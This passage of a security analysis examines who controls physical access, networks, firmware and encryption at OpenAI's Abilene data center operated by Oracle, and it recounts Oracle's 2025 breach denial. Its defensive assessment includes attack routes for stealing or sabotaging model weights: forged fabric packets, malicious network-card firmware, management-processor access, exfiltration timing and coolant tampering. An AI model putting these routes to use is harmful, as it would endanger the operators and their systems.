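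OpenAI would also be less exposed to mistakes at Oracle, since a flaw in Oracle's cloud software shouldn't reach servers that OpenAI runs with its own software. However, OpenAI would need its own control plane (the software that sets up, configures and shuts down the machines) and people to maintain it day and night. It would also have to check new servers for tampering, keep the management network up to date and screen its own administrators. Oracle has many years of practice at this, while OpenAI is still hiring for data center security.

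PORTS-Pike will host only Nvidia's AI computing equipment, so OpenAI, unlike an ordinary tenant, can't switch to another chipmaker there if it finds a serious security flaw in Nvidia's hardware.

The direct lease probably gives OpenAI more control overall, provided it hires enough good people to use that control. If OpenAI runs the servers badly, having Oracle as an intermediary would have been safer. Neither site has opened, so there is no operating record to compare with Abilene's.

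A direct lease could also be harder to leave. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle lasts five years, while the PORTS-Pike leases last 20. Nvidia's filing refers to OpenAI ending a lease "in accordance with its terms", so OpenAI can leave under some conditions. The companies have not published those conditions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could end a lease if SB Energy failed to keep intruders out.

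## Who controls physical access

Keeping intruders away from OpenAI's models depends on who can let people onto the campus, into a building, into a data hall (a room full of servers) and inside a server. At Abilene, Oracle probably controls every level of access except entry to the campus. The Abilene lease would settle many of the remaining doubts, but it is not public.

| Entry to | What a person could reach | Who probably decides at Abilene | Evidence |
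|---|---|---|---|
| The campus | The grounds, construction areas and outdoor power equipment | Lancium and Crusoe | Weak |
| A building | Offices, electrical rooms and cooling pumps | Oracle, once it has taken over the building | Moderate |
| A data hall | Server racks, network cables and coolant connections | Oracle | Fairly strong |
| The inside of a server | Chips, drives and internal connections | Oracle | Strong |

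### The campus

Lancium owns the land, and the Texas tax registry lists its companies and Oracle as operators that control access to the eight data centers. Lancium has no servers there, so its control most likely covers the grounds and the power equipment. ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported in July that Lancium will own the land and manage the site at another Crusoe campus, in Childress, Texas. The companies may have a similar arrangement at Abilene, but this is a guess.

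Crusoe must also have a large say in who enters, because its construction workers come in every day. Crusoe's *Workplace Site Lead*, an advertisement for a job at Abilene, lists duties that include hosting "executive visits, client walkthroughs, and VIP tours" and setting up badges for Crusoe's new employees. Data center companies are usually careful about such visits. When a journalist asked for tours for Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026), some companies refused and others required a nondisclosure agreement.

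Oracle could ask Lancium or Crusoe to turn someone away, but it would struggle to run the campus entrances alone while Crusoe builds for Microsoft next door.

### The buildings

Oracle's job advertisements are the best new evidence that it controls physical access to the finished buildings. In spring 2025, Oracle advertised for a director to manage a team supporting the "production Data Center Security Systems" in Abilene. Such systems normally include electronic locks and cameras, and Oracle would have little need for a dedicated team to support them if its landlord controlled access. The tax registry also supports this conclusion.

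However, some landlords do control entry. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes a lease between Applied Digital, a data center developer, and CoreWeave, a cloud company that, like Oracle, fills rented buildings with AI servers. Under the lease, the landlord's access control systems cover entry to both the building and the space CoreWeave rents.

Crusoe does similar work at some of its data centers. Its job advertisement *Director of Physical Security & Compliance* (2026) lists enforcing "zero-trust entry to server halls", which means checking people at each entry even if they are already inside the building. But the job covers all of Crusoe's data centers, including those where it runs its own cloud and would naturally control the halls, so this is weaker evidence about Abilene than Oracle's advertisement, which is about that site.

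Before Oracle takes over a building, Crusoe and its contractors presumably decide who enters. Crusoe also handles the installation of security equipment. Crusoe's *Security Program Manager* describes someone who delivers fences, gates and access control for construction projects and checks the designs against "Crusoe and customer requirements". Oracle could therefore have specified the locks, and OpenAI could have passed requirements to Crusoe through Oracle.

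### The data halls and the servers

In May 2026 Oracle was hiring technicians at Abilene to install, repair and remove servers, according to *Data Center Technician 2*, an advertisement copied to UNC Charlotte's job board. Applicants had to pass a background check and agree to the use of biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, for "identity verification and access control". These technicians need to enter the halls and open the servers, so Oracle must be able to authorize both.

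Oracle's published policy, *Physical and Environmental Security*, requires visitors to register and Oracle personnel to escort them. But the policy applies to "Oracle facilities", which may not include every part of a building that Oracle rents. Oracle has separate requirements for the companies that provide its data centers and checks their security using independent auditors' reports. An auditor can confirm that a landlord has a rule about visitors but may miss an occasion when a technician ignores it.

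Nvidia or a server manufacturer might also sometimes send a specialist to investigate a fault that Oracle's technicians can't fix. Oracle would normally admit the specialist and decide which machines to open. Technicians usually have to shut a server down before they open it, so OpenAI may notice unexpected work through its own monitoring, even if it has nobody in the room.

No public source shows whether OpenAI's employees can enter the halls at Abilene without Oracle's permission. A customer of OpenAI's size would probably negotiate the right to visit and inspect them. A right to open the servers would be less common, because a mistake could damage equipment that Oracle owns and has promised to keep running.

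### Whom Oracle and OpenAI have tried to hire

In early 2025, before the first servers arrived, the trade publication DCD found that Oracle was recruiting staff for Abilene, including a senior manager of data center operations, three site leads, a physical security manager and at least 35 technicians. DCD concluded that the site "appears to be run by Oracle".

Even earlier, in late 2024, Oracle advertised for a *Security Manager, Data Center Security Operations* in Abilene to handle "risk assessments, incident response and investigations". The security team is also Oracle's "primary interface with all clients" on these matters, so OpenAI would probably take a complaint about an intruder to this team. In spring 2025 Oracle added a more senior post in Abilene, *Head of Data Center Physical Security Operations*.

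OpenAI has advertised for its own specialists:

- OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Manager*, from 2025, describes the "primary point of contact for all physical security matters" during construction and operation.
- OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead*, from 2026, includes overseeing barriers and secure doors, training on-site security teams and conducting "regular security audits".
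- OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer*, also from 2026, involves setting security standards "across diverse infrastructure deployment models" and working with outside providers.

These job advertisements don't prove that OpenAI controls physical access to its data centers. They describe work the company wants done, which its contracts may not allow. OpenAI could hire an auditor, for example, whom Oracle has no obligation to admit. It may also have changed some of the posts or never filled them.

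None of OpenAI's three job advertisements names a site. The design work they describe fits Milam County and PORTS-Pike better than Abilene, where Crusoe began the first building in 2024. The engineer's job may cover both kinds of site, since "diverse infrastructure deployment models" could easily mean cloud contracts as well as direct leases. At Abilene, the engineer could write a standard for Oracle to follow, but OpenAI would still need a contract to make it binding.

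### Construction beside running computers

When Abilene opened, far more people were building the campus than running it. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) reports more than 5,600 construction workers on the site every day. A September 2025 news article, *OpenAI, Oracle Show Off First Stargate Data Center in Texas*, puts the number above 6,000, compared with the nearly 1,700 permanent jobs Oracle expects at the finished campus.

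Oladimeji (2025) reported on September 30 that Oracle was using the first two buildings for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that only Building 1 was fully running by then, because a satellite image showed trucks and construction equipment still beside Building 2. It dates the full opening of Building 2 to late December. If Oracle spreads its permanent staff evenly over the eight buildings, the campus had between 13 and 28 construction workers in September for every permanent worker in a running building, depending on which accounts are right.

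The overlap lasted for more than a year. Crusoe planned to fit out data halls in Building 4 until March 2026, according to a Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 were running by late May. On September 10, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI puts the opening of the last two around November 1, based on the pace of the earlier buildings and without direct confirmation. Construction for Microsoft will continue next door into late 2027.

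Most of these workers had no reason to go near a running server, but a large, changing workforce makes it easier for an intruder to blend in. A worker could also hide a device in a building before it opens, when security is looser, or cut a cable by accident. Oracle wrote in *Physical Security Operations Manager* (2026), a job advertisement for Abilene posted in May, that temporary systems and frequent handoffs during the move from construction to operation "create elevated risk and high alarm volume". The new manager was to "establish and scale" a security monitoring operation across several campuses. This suggests that the operation was still developing eight months after the first servers at Abilene went live, although Oracle may only have been expanding it to more sites.

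The most effective way for data center companies to limit the risk is probably to separate builders from running computers with a fence, different entrances and badges that work on only one side. Amazon Web Services, for example, has advertised for a security specialist near Houston to help "maintain construction boundaries" at a new campus. The boundary has to move each time a building opens. Someone needs to cancel the builders' badges, change any temporary locks and search the rooms before servers with valuable data start running there.

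Background checks can reveal false identities and relevant convictions, but someone recruited by a foreign government may well have a clean record. Oracle requires checks for its own technicians at Abilene, but public sources don't show whether everyone who works for Crusoe's subcontractors has to pass them.

Escorts are useful when an outside worker has to enter a live area. The escort has to understand the job well enough to notice when the worker does something unnecessary, such as opening the wrong cabinet. A company could never escort thousands of builders, so escorting only works if very few of them need to enter live areas.

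Hardware inspection can catch tampering that happened before a server reached the hall. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, look for broken seals and check that the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine, is the manufacturer's version. They can also open a sample of servers to look for parts that should not be there. A building with 50,000 GPUs, at four per server, would have about 12,500 servers, too many to take them all apart. A skilled attacker might also alter a part in a way that passes all these checks. Inspectors should also examine the building's control equipment, since contractors installed it during construction.

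A tenant's installers and the landlord's builders sometimes have to work in the same room. The Applied Digital lease lets CoreWeave inspect a data hall and begin its own work there before the rent term starts. CoreWeave can find problems early this way, but each company has to keep track of the other's workers around its equipment. If the Abilene lease has a similar clause, Oracle could have started installing servers while Crusoe's contractors were still finishing the same hall.

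### Entry rights under data center leases

A landlord's right to enter depends mainly on who maintains the building. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026), a legal guide, describes three common arrangements. The landlord may maintain everything except the tenant's own property, and so need regular access. The landlord may maintain only the structure, building systems and shared areas. Or the tenant may take on almost all the maintenance, often to keep the landlord out once the building's shell is complete.

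Oracle, the tenant at Abilene, is probably responsible for maintenance there. In *Sr. Critical Facility Manager*, a February 2026 job advertisement for the site, Oracle sought experience with triple net leases, under which tenants pay for maintenance, or with buildings that other companies operate, and described the infrastructure as "operated by third parties". Bishop and Kuschel note that a tenant responsible for maintenance sometimes hires a company connected to the landlord to do it. Crusoe would fit this description because it is a partner in the joint venture that owns the buildings. If Oracle hired Crusoe, Crusoe's technicians would enter under a service contract with Oracle, and Oracle could replace Crusoe if it had negotiated that right.

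Even landlords with maintenance duties usually face strict limits on access. According to the New England Real Estate Journal, a data center tenant may require as much as 15 business days' notice for a routine visit. The tenant can also declare some areas off limits to the landlord, its employees and any prospective lenders or buyers. Landlords who enter have to follow the tenant's security program.

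Lenders seldom need to enter a running data center and care more about being able to take over the property if the owner defaults. A tenant can protect itself with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to respect the lease after a takeover. The new owner would then normally have the same entry rights as the old one. The Applied Digital lease also requires that a new landlord not be a competitor of CoreWeave or under sanctions. The landlord must have experience with similar services, including liquid cooling, or hire an operator that does. A similar term at Abilene would reduce the risk that a foreclosure puts an unsuitable company in charge of the buildings that house OpenAI's computers.

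Utilities usually have easements, which are rights to cross or enter land to maintain lines and pipes. An easement for a power line does not ordinarily let the utility's workers into a data hall. Lancium owns the electrical infrastructure on the Abilene campus, so outside power workers should have even less reason to go near the servers there.

Firefighters can enter in an emergency without the landlord's or tenant's permission. Police generally need consent or a warrant unless there is an emergency. Data center leases now routinely include procedures for handling law-enforcement requests, according to BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026). A procedure might require the landlord to call the tenant as soon as officers arrive, unless the law forbids it. This gives the tenant a chance to check the warrant and limit the search to the equipment it covers.

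At Abilene, any such protections in the building lease would belong to Oracle as the tenant, not to OpenAI.

### A coolant repair in a live hall

Coolant repairs are a useful test of who controls physical access because they bring building technicians very close to the servers. Crusoe says that each building at Abilene holds about a million gallons of water in a closed loop, and that chillers cool the water with outside air. In liquid-cooled halls, separate coolant usually runs through the servers and passes its heat to the building's water in a coolant distribution unit. A pipe beside one of these units could start to drip while OpenAI is training a model.

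Either Oracle or Crusoe might be the first to notice an incident. Oracle's *Facility Operations Center Network Engineer* (2025) describes an Abilene employee who watches alarms from the building systems and is the "first point of contact" for incidents on the campus. Crusoe plans similar monitoring from a center in Dallas, and its *Senior Manager, Facilities Remote Operations Center* (2026) calls the center's staff "the first line of detection". If both companies receive an alarm, they need to have agreed in advance which of them responds.

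Who employs the worker probably depends on which side of the distribution unit is leaking. Oracle may maintain the side that cools its servers. At a site in Red Oak, Texas, Oracle has advertised for someone to run "Oracle-owned liquid cooling" in halls it rents from other companies, and it could have the same arrangement at Abilene.

The evidence conflicts on who operates the building itself. In June 2025, Oracle advertised for a *Chief Data Center Building Engineer* to lead the operation and maintenance of chillers and pumps at Abilene. Eight months later, it described the infrastructure there as "operated by third parties". In mid-2026, Oracle was hiring a manager to build an "in-house self-perform maintenance program" for cooling at Abilene, according to a copy of the advertisement on Pure Michigan Talent Connect. But in August, Crusoe still listed Abilene among the data centers it designs,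 builds and operates, and Epoch AI describes Oracle as "the chip owner rather than the facility operator".

The best explanation is that Crusoe or its contractors have done much of the work while Oracle builds up its own team. Crusoe's August statement isn't limited to the first two buildings, so it is stronger evidence than the company's 2024 announcement that Crusoe has a role in the other six. The worker in this case is probably a Crusoe employee or subcontractor if the leak is on the building's side, and an Oracle employee or contractor if it is on the server side. Oracle may eventually do the work on both sides.

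Oracle almost certainly admits the worker to the hall. It describes its facility manager as its "operational authority on site" and its main contact with landlords and service providers. The manager or a delegate would confirm that the repair is genuine, check the worker's identity and arrange an escort.

Oracle can also refuse entry. If the worker has not passed a background check, Oracle can ask Crusoe for someone else, but the leak will continue in the meantime. The same advertisement asks for a manager who can "hold vendors accountable without direct authority". Oracle's manager may therefore be able to keep a contractor's employee out of the hall but not to tell that person how to do the repair. Crusoe can decline to start if its technicians consider the work unsafe.

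The landlord might have a right to enter anyway if the leak threatens the building. A lease template published by Skyes Over London lists active leaks, fire and structural danger as emergencies, while ordinary repairs require written notice, approval and an escort. The template has little legal authority, but exceptions of this kind are common. A lease needs to define an emergency carefully, or a landlord could call a slow drip an emergency and skip the usual checks.

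When a worker comes to repair a leak near servers that OpenAI is using for training, OpenAI probably can't refuse the worker entry unless its contract with Oracle gives it that right. If OpenAI hears about the repair before it starts, it can still protect itself by moving the training job to other servers and clearing the model weights from the machines near the leak. This would slow the training run but leave little worth stealing on those machines.

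The worker should also have to report any damage. The public *Data Center Rules and Regulations* of QTS, another data center company, require contractors to avoid interrupting operations on the data center floor and to report every outage or any damage to the manager. At Abilene, such a report might go from a subcontractor to Crusoe and then to Oracle. OpenAI would see it only if Oracle had agreed to share such reports.

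### The same repair under a direct lease

At Milam County or PORTS-Pike, SB Energy or one of its contractors would probably send the worker, whichever side of the distribution unit needed the repair, because SB Energy has told investors that it provides everything "through the rack". OpenAI, as the tenant, would normally admit the worker to the hall and could refuse anyone who had not met its requirements. It could also pause the training job without waiting for a cloud provider to warn it about the repair.

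OpenAI would need someone on site at all hours to check and escort the worker. If nobody is available, it has to choose between a delay and an unsupervised repair. SB Energy could also argue that it isn't responsible for a missed cooling target if OpenAI kept SB Energy's technician outside. The service level agreement should specify how long OpenAI can take to approve a worker before OpenAI becomes responsible for the delay.

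OpenAI's control over the inside of the servers is less certain, because their owner may want the right to inspect or repair them. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own the hardware at the Milam County and Ohio sites, based on announcements from 2025. SoftBank's ownership now looks less likely, because those announcements predate both of OpenAI's leases with SB Energy, and SB Energy now expects customers to bring their own servers. If OpenAI rents the servers from another company instead, the two will need to agree on who may open them.

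## Who controls the networks

An intruder who can't enter a data hall may still reach its servers over a network. Abilene has at least five networks that matter for security, and probably more than one company runs them.

| Network | What it carries | Who probably runs it at Abilene | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fabric | Data that GPUs exchange during training, sometimes including pieces of the weights | Oracle owns the switches; OpenAI probably decides how traffic moves through them | Fairly strong |
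| Front-end network | Files from storage, and traffic to and from the outside world | Oracle, with OpenAI setting rules for its own traffic | Fairly strong |
| Management network | Commands that start, update and repair servers beneath their operating systems | Oracle | Moderate |
| Cloud control plane | Commands that assign, configure and shut down servers | Oracle | Strong |
| Building-control network | Commands and readings for power, cooling, doors and cameras | Oracle for doors and cameras; Crusoe, Oracle or both for power and cooling | Weak |

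The cloud control plane is software, but Oracle runs it on separate computers and restricts the traffic that can reach them, so for security purposes it works as another network.

### The training fabric

During training, GPUs exchange results over a dedicated network called the fabric, and all of them wait for the slowest transfer. Oracle (2025) calls the Abilene design OCI Zettascale10 and is offering it to other customers in clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs. That number is a goal for the product, and Abilene will probably have about half as many GPUs.

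*Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, describes how data moves between GPUs. Abilene and OpenAI's other large clusters of Nvidia GB200 servers use a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). Each GPU has a network card that can send 800 gigabits per second. Engineers split the card's connection into four or eight slower links that lead to different switches. The switches form parallel networks, called planes. MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths across all the planes. If a packet goes missing, the card stops using that path and sends the packet another way.

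Slower links also let each switch connect to more machines. A switch with 64 ports at full speed can instead have 512 ports at an eighth of the speed. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses 256 of those ports for network cards and the other 256 for links to a second layer of switches. Each second-layer switch connects to 512 first-layer switches, so two layers can join 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. A conventional network would need three or four layers for that many.

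Oracle's *Introduction* to its multiplanar networks confirms that Abilene has a two-layer fabric and uses MRC. Araujo and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, describe four clusters without naming their locations. Cluster A is probably Abilene. It has GB200 servers, four links per card, and both Nvidia switches and switches with Broadcom chips. Oracle's example also has four links per card, and Oracle installed the Abilene fabric with help from Nvidia and Arista, which makes switches with Broadcom chips.

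With four links per card, the same switches have only 256 ports, and two layers can join 256 × 128 = 32,768 cards. But OpenAI has run a training job on 50,000 GPUs in Cluster A, so the four cards in each server probably connect to four separate sets of switches. That would bring the total back to 131,072 GPUs, the same number Oracle gives in a longer article about the design.

Even 131,072 GPUs would fill fewer than three of Abilene's eight buildings. Zettascale10 can link several data centers, and Araujo and colleagues mention a way to send traffic between clusters. But the companies have not explained how the Abilene buildings are connected.

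### Who designed the fabric and who configures it

In most large networks, the switches constantly work out routes among themselves, but OpenAI turned this off. With MRC, the network card writes the whole route into each packet's address as a list of switches. Each switch removes its own number from the list and forwards the packet toward the next switch, using a table that normally never changes after installation. The company that controls the cards' software and settings therefore decides which routes the traffic takes.

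OpenAI probably controls the network at Abilene. Oracle supplies routing software and card firmware with its AI clusters, but it lets "key customers" write their own, and it identifies MRC as the specification behind the software at Abilene. Oracle credits MRC to OpenAI, Microsoft and four chip companies, and says its own role was to help deploy it. Araujo and colleagues also built a monitoring program, Clustermapper. A copy runs on every server, and together the copies test every link each millisecond.

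OpenAI writes that it "had to reboot four tier-1 switches" while training a recent model, and that it did not need to coordinate with the people running the training job. If this happened at Abilene, OpenAI can either restart Oracle's switches itself or have Oracle restart them on request.

OpenAI and Oracle probably designed the network's physical layout together. Each presents the use of several planes as its own idea, but OpenAI's Peter Hoeschele has called Abilene "our joint supercluster with Oracle".

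Oracle also calls the routing software a control plane, but it is separate from the cloud control plane. OpenAI can therefore control how data moves through the fabric and still depend on Oracle to assign and start the servers.

The network tolerates accidental faults well. During a 50,000-GPU job, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut four links. The job slowed by about a quarter for roughly a minute, then recovered without a restart.

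Someone who controlled a switch could copy the traffic passing through it, which may include pieces of the model's weights, depending on how OpenAI divides the model among the GPUs. MRC scatters each transfer's packets across switches, so a thief would need to control switches on every plane to copy all of it. Sabotage might take much less access, because each MRC packet contains the memory address where the receiving card should write the data and a key that permits the write. Anyone able to read and forge packets might be able to change numbers in the middle of a training run. This is an inference from the protocol's design, and the operators may have protections they haven't published.

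### Oracle's published division of duties

Oracle's *Security Overview* divides security work on OCI between Oracle and its customers. The customer's share is largest on a bare-metal server, where the customer installs the operating system.

| Area | Oracle's duties | Customer's duties on a bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | Guards, locks, power and hardware | None |
| Accounts | Provides the login and permission system | Protects its passwords and keys, and reviews who has access |
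| Network | Secures the physical network and blocks floods of hostile traffic | Configures its virtual network, gateways and firewall rules |
| Software | Offers secure operating system images | Secures and updates the operating system and everything above it |
| Data | Encrypts customers' communications with its services | Classifies its data and meets legal obligations |

In newer documentation, Oracle accepts sole responsibility for physical security but describes responsibility for hardware and software security as shared. If a flaw in a network card's firmware exposed OpenAI's model weights, Oracle could dispute that it was at fault by arguing that OpenAI had chosen or written the firmware.

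Oracle wrote these rules for ordinary customers, and its cloud contract with OpenAI may be different. The rules also don't mention landlords, but at Abilene, Oracle would have to rely on Lancium and Crusoe for some of the physical security it promises.

### What Oracle can see on a bare-metal server

OpenAI almost certainly uses bare-metal servers at Abilene. Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* quotes Nathan Thomas of Oracle as saying that Oracle's largest customers "deploy bare metal with their own AI-driven software and platform management". OpenAI's work on network cards would also be difficult without direct access to the hardware.

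On an ordinary cloud server, the provider runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine among customers and can usually read each customer's memory. Carne explains in an Oracle article about OCI's design that Oracle's bare-metal servers have no Oracle code on them, because Oracle moved that code to separate hardware. Oracle still describes the servers this way. Oracle's administrators therefore can't simply log in to one of OpenAI's servers and open its files unless OpenAI gives them an account.

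Oracle can see traffic on the front-end network. Everything a server sends or receives through its ordinary network card passes through a device Oracle calls the cloud control computer, which the customer cannot see or log in to. This device inspects every packet, blocks forged addresses and keeps customers' traffic apart. Oracle could use it to learn where OpenAI's servers send data, how much and when, and read anything OpenAI had not encrypted. At Abilene the device may be an Nvidia BlueField-3 card, a type Oracle already uses in its Nvidia GPU servers. Fabric traffic probably bypasses it, because the MRC cards choose their own routes.

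The cloud control computer can also protect OpenAI, because it enforces the customer's firewall rules even after an intruder has taken over the server. If OpenAI allowed its training servers to contact only a short list of addresses, an intruder would have to get past Oracle's equipment to send the weights anywhere else.

### Firmware, network cards and the management network

Oracle's strongest remaining power over a bare-metal server is its control of firmware. According to Carne, every OCI server contains an Oracle security card that erases and reinstalls firmware before a customer receives the machine and after the customer returns it. The card rewrites the management processor's firmware first, then the software that boots the main processor, and then the firmware on the network cards, drives and GPUs.

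Oracle built this system to stop one customer from leaving malware for the next. In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium showed this could happen at another cloud provider. They altered a rented server's firmware, gave the server back and later received it again with their change intact.

The security card runs commands from Oracle's cloud control plane, and OpenAI can't see or reach the card from the server. An attacker who controlled the control plane software might be able to install malicious firmware beneath OpenAI's operating system. The attacker would still have to defeat the card's check that the firmware is genuine, and the server would have to restart. OpenAI would probably notice a restart in the middle of a job, but servers often restart for ordinary repairs, and the attacker could wait for one.

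An attacker could also get in through the management network, which connects to each server's management processor, a small computer that keeps working when the server is off. Oracle explains in a manual for one of its server models that an administrator may be able to use this processor to turn the server off, create accounts and attach remote storage. An attacker could start the server from a remote disk and read any unencrypted files on the server's drives. Oracle tells customers to keep management traffic on a separate network that never connects to the internet.

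Oracle most likely runs the management network at Abilene, because its technicians repair the servers and its control plane starts them. OpenAI may have limited access, for example to restart a frozen machine, but whether it does is not public.

Network cards are valuable targets because they can read and write a server's memory directly. This access lets GPUs exchange data quickly, but it could also let malicious card firmware copy a model's weights while the model is running. Nvidia makes the MRC cards in Cluster A, OpenAI probably controls some of their software, and Oracle's security card can reinstall their firmware. A weakness at any of the three companies could therefore put the weights at risk.

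Oracle (2025) has announced a card for the front-end network that is divided into a customer's part and a provider's part. Oracle can patch the provider's part on bare-metal servers. The first cards, with AMD chips, were due in early 2026. If Abilene has such cards, Oracle may be able to update the provider's part while OpenAI is using the server.

### What encryption and attestation protect

How well encryption protects stored weights depends on who holds the keys. If OpenAI encrypts the files itself and keeps the keys outside Oracle's systems, a thief who copies Oracle's storage gets nothing useful. If Oracle's key service holds the keys, someone who controls that service might be able to decrypt the files. The companies have not published which arrangement they use.

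File encryption doesn't protect the weights while the GPUs are using them, but some processors can encrypt the contents of memory. Ubuntu's *Enable confidential computing* describes two versions on OCI, both for AMD processors. One encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so the hypervisor can't read it. The other, for bare-metal servers, encrypts all memory automatically. That stops a thief from reading a stolen memory module, but it doesn't stop malicious software on the running machine, because the processor decrypts the data whenever software reads it.

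Neither version applies to Abilene's GB200 servers, which have Nvidia processors. Nvidia offers its own memory protection for Blackwell GPUs, but there is no public sign that OpenAI uses it at Abilene.

Hardware attestation addresses a different risk, that someone has altered the server. As the machine starts, a chip takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware and signs the results with a key that never leaves the chip. OpenAI could check the fingerprints remotely and release the decryption key only if they matched an approved version, so a server with altered firmware would never receive usable weights. But attestation wouldn't stop an attacker who found a flaw in the approved firmware or stole an OpenAI administrator's login.

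Oracle considered a related method, measured boot, when it designed OCI. It decided to erase and reinstall the firmware instead, partly because measured boot was complicated and would have created more work for customers. Reinstallation gives Oracle good reason to trust a server, but OpenAI can't verify for itself what firmware the machines are running unless it has added attestation at Abilene.

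### Loading weights onto a server

Suppose OpenAI wants to load a two-terabyte model from storage onto servers at Abilene. The table shows which company probably controls each step.

| Step | Company in control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The server receives clean firmware and starts | Oracle | Documented for OCI; inferred for Abilene |
| The operating system starts and requests the weights | OpenAI | Inferred from the bare-metal design |
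| A key service checks the server and releases a decryption key | OpenAI or Oracle | Unknown |
| The storage system reads the encrypted files | Probably Oracle, unless OpenAI runs its own storage software | Inferred |
| The files cross the front-end network and the cloud control computer | Oracle | Documented for OCI; inferred for Abilene |
| The server decrypts the weights and copies them into GPU memory | OpenAI's software, on hardware that Oracle probably owns | Inferred |
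| Servers pass pieces of the weights to one another over the fabric | OpenAI probably controls the routes; Oracle owns the switches | Inferred from both companies' technical publications |

If OpenAI encrypts the model weights and keeps the keys, a thief with access to Oracle's storage system or front-end network gets little. The risk rises sharply once the server decrypts the weights, because a flaw in OpenAI's own software, the firmware beneath it or the network cards could then expose them.

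The thief would still need to get two terabytes out of the site. That takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and almost two days at a tenth of that speed. Limits on outgoing traffic could therefore give OpenAI time to notice a theft. An intruder who controlled OpenAI's servers could remove any limits set on those machines, but not those set on Oracle's equipment. So OpenAI might be safer if it doesn't control everything itself, as long as Oracle's systems are secure.

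### What OpenAI is hiring people to control

OpenAI has recruited a network technician to work in Abilene five days a week. According to OpenAI's *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment*, the technician inspects installations, tests fiber-optic cables and sometimes helps to route them. The job involves "significant time on the data-center floor", so OpenAI evidently expected Oracle to let at least one OpenAI employee into the halls during construction. OpenAI describes the campus as "partner-operated", which is consistent with Oracle running the computers. Once the work at Abilene settles down, the technician is to lead network installation at OpenAI's future data centers.

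OpenAI wants broader control in its job advertisement for a *Datacenter NetDeploy Lead*, which doesn't name a site. The lead is to choose and manage contractors, oversee the installation of switches and cables, and hand the finished network to an operations team. The equipment includes "OOB" systems, short for "out-of-band", the usual industry term for a management network. The job fits Milam County and PORTS-Pike best, because OpenAI will probably run the servers there.

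A third advertisement, OpenAI's *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026), covers both computer networks and building-control networks. OpenAI posted it in April, three months after announcing the Milam County lease. The engineer is to divide networks into sections so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another, set rules for remote access, examine the risks from suppliers' firmware, and carry out recurring audits.

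At Milam County and PORTS-Pike, SB Energy will operate the power and cooling, so an OpenAI engineer checking the building-control networks would mostly set requirements for SB Energy and test whether it meets them, rather than run the networks. At Abilene, OpenAI would need permission from Oracle, and perhaps from Crusoe, to do the same. OpenAI describes its team of data center security specialists as small, which could make it hard to audit many sites often.

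### Why the cooling system matters

No public source identifies the company that runs Abilene's building-control network. Oracle and Crusoe have both advertised for staff to watch building alarms, so they may share one network or have one each. The substations and the gas plant probably have separate control systems, run by Lancium and possibly another operator.

If the building-control network is properly separate from the servers, an intruder there can't reach the weights but could still stop the coolant pumps. Each server rack at Abilene gives off about as much heat as 90 household space heaters, so without coolant the chips would soon have to shut down, and MRC can't route around a building with no working servers.

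In early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for multiple days, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware later reported that only two buildings were then running, so "several" may include buildings that Oracle was still filling with servers. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also describes outages lasting days and attributes them to both power and cooling equipment. There is no sign of sabotage, but a saboteur could try to cause the same kind of outage.

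At the reported price of about $100,000 per chip, a building with 50,000 chips contains about $5 billion of hardware. If the chips have a useful life of five years, each day of such an outage wastes about $2.7 million of their value, not counting the delay to OpenAI's work.

An intruder might also attack more subtly, raising the coolant temperature just enough to make some chips slow down to protect themselves. Because the GPUs in a training job wait for the slowest one, a few warm racks could delay tens of thousands of chips elsewhere. OpenAI would see the slowdown but might spend days looking for a software fault. It could find the cause sooner if it received live temperature and flow readings from the building, but it is not publicly known whether Oracle and Crusoe provide them.

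## What Oracle disclosed and denied about its 2025 breaches

Oracle, which runs the servers and most of the networks at Abilene, responded to three thefts of customer data in 2025. The most disputed one involved old login servers, probably part of Oracle Cloud Classic (Gen 1), which is older than OCI, the platform OpenAI uses. Oracle publicly denied any breach of its cloud but privately told some customers about a break-in.

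### The sale and the denial

On March 20, 2025, someone using the name rose87168 offered nearly six million records for sale on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data. The seller claimed to have taken them from Oracle Cloud's single sign-on servers, which let people use one login for many services. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from the US brokerage industry's regulator, the records included encrypted passwords and files of cryptographic keys. The seller also posted a list of 140,000 internet domains belonging to supposed victims. A company can own several domains, so the number of customers may be smaller than the 140,000 journalists often report.

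The seller first demanded $20 million from Oracle, then offered the data to anyone in exchange for money or zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software maker doesn't yet know about. Companies could also pay to have their records removed. The seller admitted being unable to crack the passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Denies Cloud Breach After Hacker Offers to Sell Data*. There is little reason to doubt this admission, since it made the data less valuable. The seller's other claims deserved more suspicion because the BreachForums account was only two weeks old and had no track record.

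Oracle responded, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." It added that the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud and that no Oracle Cloud customers had lost any data. Oracle did not explain in the statement where the credentials had come from. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack*, which quotes the full statement, reports that Oracle did not answer several later requests for comment.

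### What others verified

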